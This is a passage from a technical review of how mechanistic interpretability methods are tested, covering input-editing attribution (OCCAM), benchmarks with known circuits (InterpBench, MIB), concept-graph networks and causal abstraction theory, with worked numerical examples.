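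Researchers can also train a substitute to match the original model under interventions. Ge and colleagues did this to a small extent by hiding concepts in the training images. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a much stricter standard. It splits a language model's weight matrices into components, and the model's output should stay nearly the same under *every* combination of ablations of the components that the method considers unimportant, not just when all of them are off together. Because trying every combination would take too many runs, the method draws some at random and uses gradients to search for others that cause the largest errors.

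Barez and colleagues similarly recommend training substitutes in general to match the original model's mechanisms. They also suggest looking for a mathematical limit on how much the two models' internal computations can differ when the substitute reconstructs the original's activity to a given accuracy.

### Removing the concept from the photograph

An experimenter can avoid the substitute altogether by changing the input. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, do this for classifiers whose inner workings they can't access. A language model that can read images, Gemma 3, names the concepts in a photograph. A segmentation model finds the pixels of each concept, and an inpainting model removes them and fills in the gap. The classifier then scores the edited photograph, and the concept's contribution is

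confidence on the original − confidence on the edited photograph

On 15,380 photographs, removing one concept lowered a ResNet50's confidence by 47% on average, and removing the most influential concept in each photograph lowered it by 94%. The figures for CE-FAM, an earlier method that does use the network's internal activity, were 44% and 84%. Russo and colleagues also removed several concepts at once from the input of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. One version's accuracy fell from 69% to 23% with one concept removed, and to 7% with three.

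These results concern the real classifier rather than an imitation of it, but they still depend on the editing of the photographs. Russo and colleagues compared the original and edited photographs with a standard measure of the difference between image collections and found little change overall. That measure describes whole collections, so an individual edit could still leave traces that affect the classifier.

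The size of the removed region is a bigger problem, because removing a whole object also removes its parts. In one example, OCCAM found that "parrot" and "macaw" mattered far more to a classifier than "beak" or "eye", and a generated report concluded that the classifier relied more on high-level categories than on the beak and eyes. However, any competent classifier would lose confidence with the whole bird removed, whichever parts it used. Russo and colleagues adjusted for size in the CLIP experiment, but their main comparison doesn't include random regions as large as the concepts.

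OCCAM collects its results in a graph that links classes, images, concepts and the evidence from each edit. A language model can query this graph and write a report on how the classifier treats a class. Four language models and 30 people rated reports on five classes. The graph-based reports averaged 4.78 out of 5, compared with 4.31 for reports based on plain text summaries of the same evidence. The graph records experiments, and its edges don't mean that one concept influences another inside the network.

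Experiments on the input alone can't identify such edges. Suppose one classifier recognises wheels first and uses them to recognise a truck's chassis, while another detects both separately and adds up the evidence. If the two classify every photograph the same way, including the edited ones, OCCAM will produce the same graph for both.

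## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

With an ordinary network, nobody knows whether it uses wheels to recognise a chassis or detects the two separately, so nobody can mark a recovered graph right or wrong. Some researchers therefore build networks whose mechanism they know in advance. (The known edges used to check GLANCE described how the images were made, not how the classifier worked.)

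### Two ways to build a known answer

The first way to get a network whose mechanism is known is to compile a program into its weights. Tracr, a tool from 2023, turns a program into a transformer that runs it. The program is written in RASP, a small language for operations that a transformer can perform. Because researchers have the program, they know what each component does. But as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*, compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition, so a method could do well on them and still fail on a trained network.

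The second way, which Gupta and colleagues use, is to train a network to follow a given causal graph. Suppose the graph computes s = a + b and then outputs s − c, and the researchers assign s to one unit, u, of the network. During training, they patch u with its value from another input and replace s in the graph with its value from that same input. If a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, then s = 3 and the output is 2. If the other input has s = 5, the graph's output after the swap is 5 − 1 = 4. Training penalises the network for any other output.

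This isn't enough to guarantee the mechanism, because other units can still interfere. Suppose that two further units, w₁ and w₂, both copy a, and the network computes

output = u − c + w₁ − w₂

The two copies cancel, so the network passes every test that swaps only u. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch the units outside the graph and penalise any change in the output. If w₁ takes the value 4 from another input, the output rises from 2 to 5, and training has to remove the connection to avoid the penalty.

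InterpBench contains 86 small transformers trained in this way. Of these, 85 implement compiled programs, and one implements a simplified circuit for a language task. The 16 main networks passed every swap on the validation data. Compared with the weights of compiled networks, theirs are distributed much more like those of an ordinary trained network.

Even in these networks, the known answer depends on the type of intervention. Only the components in the intended circuit affected the output under mean ablation, but other components also affected it under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate, though the result also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

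### Marking a recovered graph

Suppose someone has built a classifier that works in exactly three steps: photograph → wheel → chassis → truck. A method for finding edges gives each possible edge a score:

| Edge | In the network? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| photograph → wheel | yes | 0.9 |
| chassis → truck | yes | 0.8 |
| wheel → truck | no | 0.5 |
| wheel → chassis | yes | 0.2 |
| photograph → chassis | no | 0.1 |
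| photograph → truck | no | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the recovered graph has three edges. Two of them are true and one is false, and one true edge is missing. Precision (the share of recovered edges that are true) and recall (the share of true edges that are recovered) are therefore both 2/3.

The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The true edge scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

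These edge scores are respectable, but the only complete path in the recovered graph is photograph → wheel → truck, which the network doesn't use. Good edge scores don't guarantee that any path is right, because one missing edge can break a path and one extra edge can create a false one.

### Which methods find the known edges

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main networks. ACDC, which tests edges by intervening on them, performed best overall. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Knowing the networks' mechanisms helped reveal this difference, which had not been clear in an earlier comparison based on circuits that people had found by hand.

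Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of each edge from a single gradient, did poorly. A version that averages the gradient over several points, as Marks and colleagues did for their feature circuits, gave results statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's. Gupta and colleagues conclude that this version is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but failing to find a difference across 16 networks does not establish that the two are equally good.

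Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to larger models in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, along with one small network trained using the InterpBench method. The tasks for finding circuits are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, school science questions and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, for example, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

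Only the small network has a known circuit. For the others, Mueller and colleagues use the same faithfulness ratio as Marks and colleagues, where 1 means that the circuit's output favors the correct answer by as much as the full model's does. They measure it for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The "circuit–model distance" is the area between the resulting curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best.

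For IOI, the results for the known circuit and for GPT-2 can be set side by side:

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance in GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, one gradient | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
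| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of activity, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Averaging over inputs did best overall across the tasks, and several other methods came close. But some methods did very differently in the two columns. Exact patching had the best distance in GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. The method without interventions found the known edges about as well as the best overall method, but its circuits in GPT-2 were far less faithful.

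The columns describe different networks, and Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Still, a method's faithfulness on GPT-2 poorly predicted whether it found the right edges in a network whose mechanism is known.

The distance is also a poor measure of how well a method does on small circuits, the ones people can read. A method whose circuits recover nothing at 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards would score about 0.015, better than any method in the table.

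### Locating a concept

The benchmark's other track tests nodes. Researchers propose a variable that the model might compute, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25, and a method has to find where the model stores it. To check the method's answer, they run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the value at that location with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the location holds the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

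These are the scores for Llama-3.1, averaged over its layers:

| Candidate units | Answer position (science) | Answer position (multiple choice) | A city's continent | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the variable | 74 | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Single neurons | 69 | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| Principal components | 72 | 53 | 62 | 37 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 55 | 58 | 64 | 38 |
| The whole activity vector | 47 | 46 | 53 | 35 |

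The learned directions come from distributed alignment search, which trains them to make the swaps succeed. As expected, they were the best option for most variables. In the rows for neurons, principal components and features, the method learned only which units to select. In those rows, the sparse-autoencoder features did no better than neurons and usually did worse. This result is awkward for feature graphs, which use these features as nodes on the assumption that neurons are worse units.

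This doesn't contradict the smaller circuits that Marks and colleagues found with features, since a feature can be useful for a task without matching a variable that a researcher chose in advance. Nobody knows whether Llama has these variables, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may not use a carried 1 when it adds. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku make this plausible, because they showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of a sum.

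*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a follow-up competition. Combining several methods improved the circuits somewhat, and so did dropping edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. The entry closest to a search for trails scored whole paths from input to output. It did well on IOI in GPT-2, with a distance of 0.02, but poorly in Qwen-2.5, with 0.57. The results table has no score on the known circuit for any of the new methods.

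In the other track, adding a non-linear step to the learned directions raised the score for a city's continent in Llama from 75 to as much as 84. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can appear to find variables that aren't in the model, so the gains need further checks.

### Putting published circuits on trial

Before *MIB* appeared, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had asked in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* whether well-known circuits meet the standards that people implicitly claim for them. They devised three strict tests:

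- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the full model does.
- Minimality: every edge matters more than edges on random paths added to the circuit.

Two compiled Tracr circuits passed all three tests, so the tests can identify a true mechanism, at least in an easy case. The four circuits found in trained transformers did worse. The circuit for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for IOI and for comparing years failed every test.

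The equivalence test is oddly harsh because it counts how often a circuit outperforms the model but ignores by how much. A circuit can fail by doing very slightly worse than the model on 90 of 100 prompts, yet pass if it does much better on 50 and much worse on the other 50. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues also stress that the failed circuits are far from random. The minimality failures are more useful because they identify edges that don't belong. In two of the circuits, removing 20% of the edges made little difference.

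Later work has tested the scores used to evaluate circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made pairs of circuits of equal size by swapping some components of published or known circuits for others. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the better score on the usual faithfulness metric also gave the model's own answers more often on new prompts.

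With resample ablation, the score usually ranked the better of two circuits higher. It ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 4.4 to 7.8% of pairs for four published circuits, and in 0.7 to 16.3% for ten InterpBench networks. Among circuits that four discovery methods produced for the published tasks, the error rate was 13.2 to 24.4%. With zero ablation, the score was much less reliable. On the year-comparison task, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs. In one InterpBench network, it did so in 71.7% of comparisons with the known mechanism, and choosing the circuit it ranked higher lowered agreement by 61 percentage points on average.

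Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong preferences to the replaced inputs that a circuit's components receive. A circuit can score well because it handles those inputs well, rather than because it matches how the model works. Restoring some of the intact model's signals in 100 selected cases reversed 96 of the wrong preferences.

Their standard for the "better" circuit is itself behavioural and is measured under resample ablation, so the zero-ablation results partly show that the two kinds of ablation give different results. This is expected in InterpBench, because its networks were trained to behave correctly when activations are swapped, but not when they are set to zero. The errors under resample ablation are harder to dismiss, since both measures used the same intervention. Many of these errors involved only small differences, but 1,138 of those in InterpBench involved differences of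 at least 5 points.

The tests above cover where a mechanism is. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test explanations of what each component does, using the original programs as the answer key. This is closer to checking the labels on a concept graph's nodes.

### Networks that have to use a concept graph

Another option is to build the graph into the network, so that it does not have to be recovered. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) does this by modifying the concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts labelled concepts and then computes its answer from them. In the standard model, every concept feeds directly into the answer and none feeds into another. The modified version lets concepts feed into each other, and the network learns which ones do.

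An encoder turns the image into a separate list of numbers, uᵢ, for each concept i. The network then predicts each concept from its parents in the graph and from its own list:

vᵢ = fᵢ(parents of vᵢ, uᵢ)

Training rewards correct concepts and penalises loops, and a threshold removes weak edges. The training images need a label for every concept, but the researchers generated these labels automatically for one dataset.

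The price in accuracy is modest. These figures are percentages over all concepts and final answers:

| Network | Checkmark (synthetic) | dSprites (shapes) | CelebA (faces) | CIFAR10 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.15 | 99.53 | 79.55 | 94.85 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.34 | 99.55 | 79.00 | 92.17 |
| Learned concept graph | 88.24 | 99.44 | 78.23 | 93.32 |

Dominici and colleagues say that their models match ordinary networks, and give "within one percentage point" as an example of competitive accuracy. Their models come that close to the ordinary network only on dSprites.

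The graph affects what the network does. On CelebA, correcting seven groups of mistaken concepts raised the accuracy of the remaining concepts and answers by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy rose because each correction spread along the graph's edges, whereas in a standard bottleneck correcting one concept can't improve another.

In a second experiment, they blocked every path between two concepts by holding the concepts in between at fixed values. Changing the first concept then had exactly zero effect on the second, on all four datasets. But the design guarantees this result, because the first concept can affect the second only through the concepts held fixed.

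The guarantee is also limited because each uᵢ comes from the whole image. Suppose someone blocks every path from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick" to remove a bias. The "attractive" concept then no longer influences the lipstick node. But that node still receives its own list of numbers, which may encode the facial features that led the network to predict "attractive", so those features may still affect the lipstick prediction.

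One published example is hard to reconcile with the published graph for CelebA. In the graph, "attractive" is a direct cause of "wearing lipstick". In a graph without loops, switching on "wearing lipstick" therefore can't switch on "attractive", but in the example it does. The graph and the example may come from different training runs.

### Training concepts to carry the effect

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) present CCW-Net, a simpler structure with no edges between concepts, in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. It converts the last hidden layer of an existing network into one vector per labelled concept and computes the output from those vectors alone. A vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can carry further detail.

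Extra training losses use interventions to shape the concepts' effects. Switching on an absent concept should leave the output unchanged, and the present concepts should produce the correct output by adding up their separate contributions. (Rountree and colleagues call the first requirement "necessity", but it differs from the necessity of a trail.)

They then estimated how much of the concepts' total effect on the output came from concepts that were present:

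| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the extra losses | Earlier concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving a simulated car | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Identifying birds | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

In the first two rows, the earlier model did no better than if the effect had been spread evenly over all concepts, present or absent. Yet it predicted the aircraft concepts with over 90% accuracy and the driving concepts with 90%. Accurate prediction of a concept is therefore poor evidence that a network uses it, even in a network designed to explain its decisions. Similarly, in one set of runs, corrupting 10% of the training labels for the aircraft task cut the share from 97.3% to 71.6% but barely changed concept accuracy.

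Most of the improvement comes from the architecture, in which an absent concept has a vector near zero and contributes almost nothing. The extra losses add a few points. In the driving task, CCW-Net's error was much higher than the earlier model's (0.0419 against 0.0015), although both could complete the track.

A high share doesn't mean the explanation is complete. In the aircraft task, each concept's vector has 16 numbers, and its direction can carry any information that helps with steering. "Lead pursuit" may therefore affect the controls for reasons that have little to do with lead pursuit. The split between the two present concepts was also unstable. When the aircraft was in lead pursuit and climbing, "lead pursuit" carried an average of 62.8% of the effect over ten training runs, with a margin of error of 16 points.

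Both designs show that a network can make decisions through readable concepts with little loss of accuracy on most of the tasks tested. They provide no evidence that a graph extracted from an ordinary network is right, because an ordinary network has no layer of readable concepts that everything must pass through. CCW-Net keeps most of the original network but replaces its final stage, so its explanations describe the replacement rather than the original stage.

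### From small networks to large ones

Gupta and colleagues treat InterpBench as a minimum standard. They argue that if a method can't find the right circuit in a tiny network with one task, it won't give faithful results in a large language model. This is generally reasonable, but a method can also fail because of the networks' special training. That training left the networks with very small gradients, which may be why EAP did poorly on them. EAP found circuits in GPT-2 and Llama that scored well on faithfulness, though nobody knows whether those circuits were right.

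It is even less safe to assume that success on a small network will carry over to a large one. Each InterpBench network runs a single algorithm and has too few features to show superposition, the main obstacle to naming concepts in large models. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their tests for this reason. The benchmarks also contain no image classifiers, so they do not directly test the graphs of Kori and colleagues or the Visual Concept Connectome.

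According to Barez and colleagues, the field still lacks widely accepted benchmarks, and it is unclear whether a network has an objectively correct mechanistic explanation. Constructed networks avoid that question only because someone chose the mechanism in advance. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks that implement many circuits at once, which would be a harder and more realistic test.

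## What theory says a concept graph can establish

Causal abstraction defines exactly what it means for a network to follow a graph. This definition made it possible for Gupta and colleagues to train networks to follow a chosen graph, an approach that *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) had described earlier. It also specifies what a graph extracted from an ordinary network would have to get right, though several results limit what passing the test proves.

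### When a graph is true of a network

Causal abstraction compares a network with a simpler graph in which every node has a rule for computing its value from its parents. A translation τ converts the network's activity into values for the nodes, and a matching translation ω converts interventions on the network into interventions on the graph. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call the graph an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention I that has a counterpart in the graph,

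τ(network under I) = graph under ω(I)

Intervening on the network and then translating its state into concepts must give the same result as translating the original state and the intervention into concepts and then intervening on the graph. The 2020 graph by Kori and colleagues has arrows but no rules for computing one concept from another, so it makes no predictions that this test could contradict.

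*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then S + z. Suppose that a unit u seems to hold S on a scale ten times larger, so the translation is S = u/10. An interchange intervention, the kind of swap that Gupta and colleagues used in training, tests this in three steps:

1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 6, 9), and record u, which is 100.
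2. Run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but hold u at 100.
3. In the graph, keep the base input but set S to 100/10 = 10. The graph's output is 10 + 3 = 13.

The hypothesis passes this test if the network also outputs 13. Other answers would show that u carries something else:

| What u carries | Network's output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 13 |
| y + z | 16 |
| x + z | 15 |
| x + y + z | 19 |
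| Nothing that the output depends on | 6 |

The last row shows this test's advantage over a probe. A network could contain a copy of x + y that no later layer reads. A probe would find the copy, but swapping its value would leave the output at 6.

Researchers such as Mueller and colleagues repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report the share that give the predicted output, called the interchange intervention accuracy. Requiring a perfect score is still weaker than requiring the equation to hold, because the score depends only on the outputs, not on the values of the nodes in between. Even small tasks allow many swaps. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that compares two pairs of shapes. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base input and a separate source for each of two intermediate values. Geiger and colleagues set this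 network's weights by hand, and it passes every swap.

The definition is demanding enough to reject graphs that look obviously right. In another example, Geiger and colleagues take a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers:

p = ReLU(a − b), q = ReLU(b − a), r = ReLU(a + b)

y = (p + q + r)/2

For a = 5 and b = 3, this gives (2 + 0 + 8)/2 = 5. Geiger and colleagues merge p and q into a single yes-or-no node, "is a at least as large as b?", and their graph outputs a if the answer is yes and b if it is no. The graph is correct for every ordinary input. But if we patch in p and q from the input (1, 4), where they are 0 and 3, the network outputs (0 + 3 + 8)/2 = 5.5. In the graph, the same swap changes the answer to "no", so the output is b = 3. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the difference between a and b, which the yes-or-no node discards. The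 graph therefore does not meet Geiger and colleagues' definition of an abstraction, although they present it as one.

### Several graphs can pass on one network

Passing every swap doesn't make a graph the only correct one. Suppose the network for adding three numbers copies x, y and z into three units and adds all three at the output. To test a graph that adds x and y first, we can match S to the first two units together, with the translation S = (first unit) + (second unit). Swapping both units gives 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, as the graph predicts. To test a graph that adds y and z first, we can match y + z to the last two units. Swapping those gives 1 + 6 + 9 = 16, again as predicted. Both graphs pass for all inputs, although the network never adds two of the numbers before the third.

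A more detailed graph settles the question here. If x, y and z each have their own node, swapping x alone should give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and it does. A network that had already merged x and y into one unit would have no unit for x alone. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) takes a similar approach with GPT-2 small, comparing five hypotheses at each layer: one that the model has not added anything yet, three that it has added a particular pair, and one that it has added all three numbers.

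Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass in networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched in two ways:

- Starting from the network, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each sub-network's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activity. There were 535.8 per sub-network on average, or about 45,500 in total.
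- Starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR, they searched for units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches found by the second rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match in the second.

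The 85 sub-networks are the weaker part of this evidence. Méloux and colleagues tested only whether a sub-network could do the task alone, so a sub-network can count even if the intact network doesn't rely on it. Two sub-networks also count separately if they differ by only one idle connection. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter standard would require a causal reason for leaving components out. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed intervention tests.

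It is also unclear how far the numbers apply to large models. Real models learn many tasks, and training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though with no clear further change beyond four gates. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that reproduced those layers' output. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

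Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. It didn't narrow the options to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They point to a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

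### Translations that do the network's work

The translations above were simple sums and divisions, but causal abstraction itself doesn't require them to be simple. Some freedom is necessary because concepts rarely line up with single units. Suppose a network stores two concepts, a and b, as

h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b

To swap a alone, an experimenter has to translate the units' values into concepts, change a, and translate back. If a = 1 and b = 2, the units hold 3 and −1. Replacing a with 5 and translating back gives 7 and 3. Distributed alignment search, which produced the learned directions in *MIB*, translates this way. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, which can only rotate or reflect the activation space, so every concept corresponds to a fixed set of directions. *Interpretability at Scale*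 (2023) studies the language model Alpaca under the same restriction.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the definition becomes empty without such a restriction. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
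2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
3. Every possible output can be produced from some state of every layer.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof is easier to understand if we think of the translation as a lookup table. Every input leaves a distinct pattern of activity, so the pattern identifies the input. A swap creates a combination such as "S from the source input, everything else from the base input", which the translation has to convert back into activity. We can define the translation to use any activity that no other combination already uses, including activity from which the later layers will produce the answer that the algorithm requires. The network then appears to follow the algorithm because the answers were built into the lookup table.

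Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such translations can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models on IOI, the name-completion task that also appears in *MIB*. The algorithm's intermediate step determines the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear translation, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. An eight-layer translation scored nearly perfectly throughout training, although the largest model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear translation's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only once training was complete.

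Flexible translations can also hide real differences between layers. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, linear translations worked well in the first two layers but much less well in the third, which would suggest where the network holds each comparison. Non-linear translations scored close to the maximum in every layer.

One reply is to allow only linear translations. The results for Pythia support this, but they don't prove that the network's concepts are linear. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are not, and say they find the linear hypothesis intuitively appealing here but can't justify it formally. Even the linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the translation may have learned part of the task itself. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would give a useful baseline, because any success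 there must come from the translation.

Testing on new inputs is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, as one would expect of a lookup table. But the choice of new inputs matters, because the same kind of translation had passed tests on unseen sentences that reused the training names.

Méloux and colleagues note that defenders of distributed alignment search have argued that an explanation need only predict and control the model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues object that success on one set of prompts supports conclusions about other prompts only if it rules out explanations that would fail on those other prompts. For example, they point out that classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features have failed when the data changed.

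None of these safeguards would rule out either of the two graphs for adding three numbers. Both graphs use a linear translation, hold for every input, and correctly predict the result of every swap they describe.

### Matching outputs without matching steps

A graph can also reproduce a network's outputs perfectly without containing any of the network's internal steps. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) built such graphs in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*. Their "concepts" are sets of input variables rather than patterns of internal activity. One example is the words "take", "it" and "easy", which together mean "calm down".

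The graph has three layers. At the bottom is a node for each input variable, which is on if the variable is present and off if the experimenter has masked it. In the middle is a node for each set of variables, which is on only if the whole set is present. The output is the sum of the weights of the active sets. If v(T) is the network's score when only the variables in T are present, the weight of a set S is

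w(S) = the sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where |S| is the number of variables in S. For two variables, a and b, this gives

w(a) = v(a) − v(nothing)

w(b) = v(b) − v(nothing)

w(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(nothing)

Suppose the network scores 1 when variables a and b are both masked, 3 when only a is visible, 2 when only b is visible and 9 when both are visible. The weights are then 2 for a, 1 for b and 9 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 5 for the pair. Together with the starting score of 1, they add up to 9, the score for the complete input.

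Ren and colleagues prove that the graph matches the network on all 2ⁿ ways of masking n variables, and conclude that it encodes the same logic as the network. The proof is correct, but the match would hold for any function, because the formula rewrites 2ⁿ scores as 2ⁿ weights without losing information. A list of daily temperatures can be rewritten in the same way, as a starting temperature and a list of changes.

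These two networks both compute "a or b" for inputs of 0 and 1:

| Network | Hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First | h = ReLU(a + b − 1), active if both inputs are on | a + b − h |
| Second | h = ReLU(1 − a − b), active if neither input is on | 1 − h |

The two networks have the same scores for all four inputs, so their graphs are also the same, with weights of 1 for a, 1 for b and −1 for the pair. The pair's weight corresponds to a real unit in the first network but to nothing in the second. An intervention shows this difference when both inputs are on, because setting h to 0 raises the first network's output from 1 to 2 but leaves the second's at 1.

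The more informative finding is that the graphs can be small. Most weights were close to zero, and Ren and colleagues report that 10 to 100 sets were usually enough to approximate a network's scores on one input. This is a real fact about how the scores depend on the input, and it didn't have to be true. However, it partly depends on what replaces the masked variables. Suppose a network computes a × b and both inputs are 2:

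| Value used for masked inputs | Starting score | w(a) | w(b) | w(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both graphs match the network perfectly on their own masked inputs, but one contains a single concept and the other contains three. Ren and colleagues choose the replacement values partly to make the graph sparser, while keeping each value close to its variable's average. They point out that changing these values never affects the exact match, so we can't use the match to tell which set of concepts is right. They then simplify the graph further by grouping variables that several sets share, which adds layers that don't represent layers of the network.

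### What removing one concept can hide

The pair's weight is useful for a different purpose, which is to detect cases where removing one concept at a time gives the wrong picture. Here are three ways that a network might combine two concepts, a and b, when both are 1:

| Output y | Change without a | Change without b | Change without both | w(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
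| (a + b)/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| a × b | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

With max(a, b), neither concept seems to matter, while with a × b, each seems to account for the whole output. The effects of removing each concept alone add up to the effect of removing both only in the middle row. The Shapley value, a popular way of dividing credit among inputs, doesn't distinguish the three cases. It gives a and b 0.5 each in every row because, as Ren and colleagues explain, it splits each interaction equally among its members.

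Removing concepts in pairs would reveal the difference here, but not if three concepts can replace each other, as in max(a, b, c), where removing any two changes nothing. A graph with 20 concepts has 190 pairs but more than a million possible sets, so researchers can't test every set. Similarly, if two trails each suffice for a prediction, a necessity test would reject both.

A network can also respond to the removal itself. *The Hydra Effect* reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without randomly switching off parts, so it isn't just a skill that such training teaches. A toy version is

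y = a + r, with r = 0.7 × ReLU(1 − a)

When a is 1, r is 0 and a supplies the entire output. Setting a to 0 raises r to 0.7, so the output falls by only 0.3. Unlike the second concept in max(a, b), which was active all along, r was inactive before the intervention, and observing the intact network would not have revealed its role as a backup.

To measure what a contributed in the intact network, the experimenter can remove a and hold r at its normal value of 0. The output then falls by 1. Both results are correct: the fall of 1 helps explain how the network produced this particular output, while the fall of 0.3 shows what would happen if the concept were deleted, for example to remove a bias.

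### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues use the causal ladder to sort such claims. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests unless the user succeeds with a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards.

| Evidence | Finding | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Activity in a layer predicts refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
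| Intervention | Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* mechanism for refusal, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the safeguards failed, a certain change would have led to refusal | The change would have worked in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

An automatic label for a feature belongs in the first row, even if it accurately predicts when the feature will be active on new text. A successful ablation of a circuit belongs in the second row. It shows an effect for one type of ablation on one set of prompts, and other circuits might have the same effect.

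Joshi and colleagues also examined the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, for example by using "encodes" to describe the result of a patching experiment. They caution that such verbs may just be conventional in the field, so the figure measures potential misreadings more than false claims.

They describe counterfactual claims as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems too pessimistic for a specific change to a specific network. Anyone with access to a network's weights can run it twice on the same brain scan, once with a unit switched off, whereas medical researchers can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and change every unit in a network exactly.

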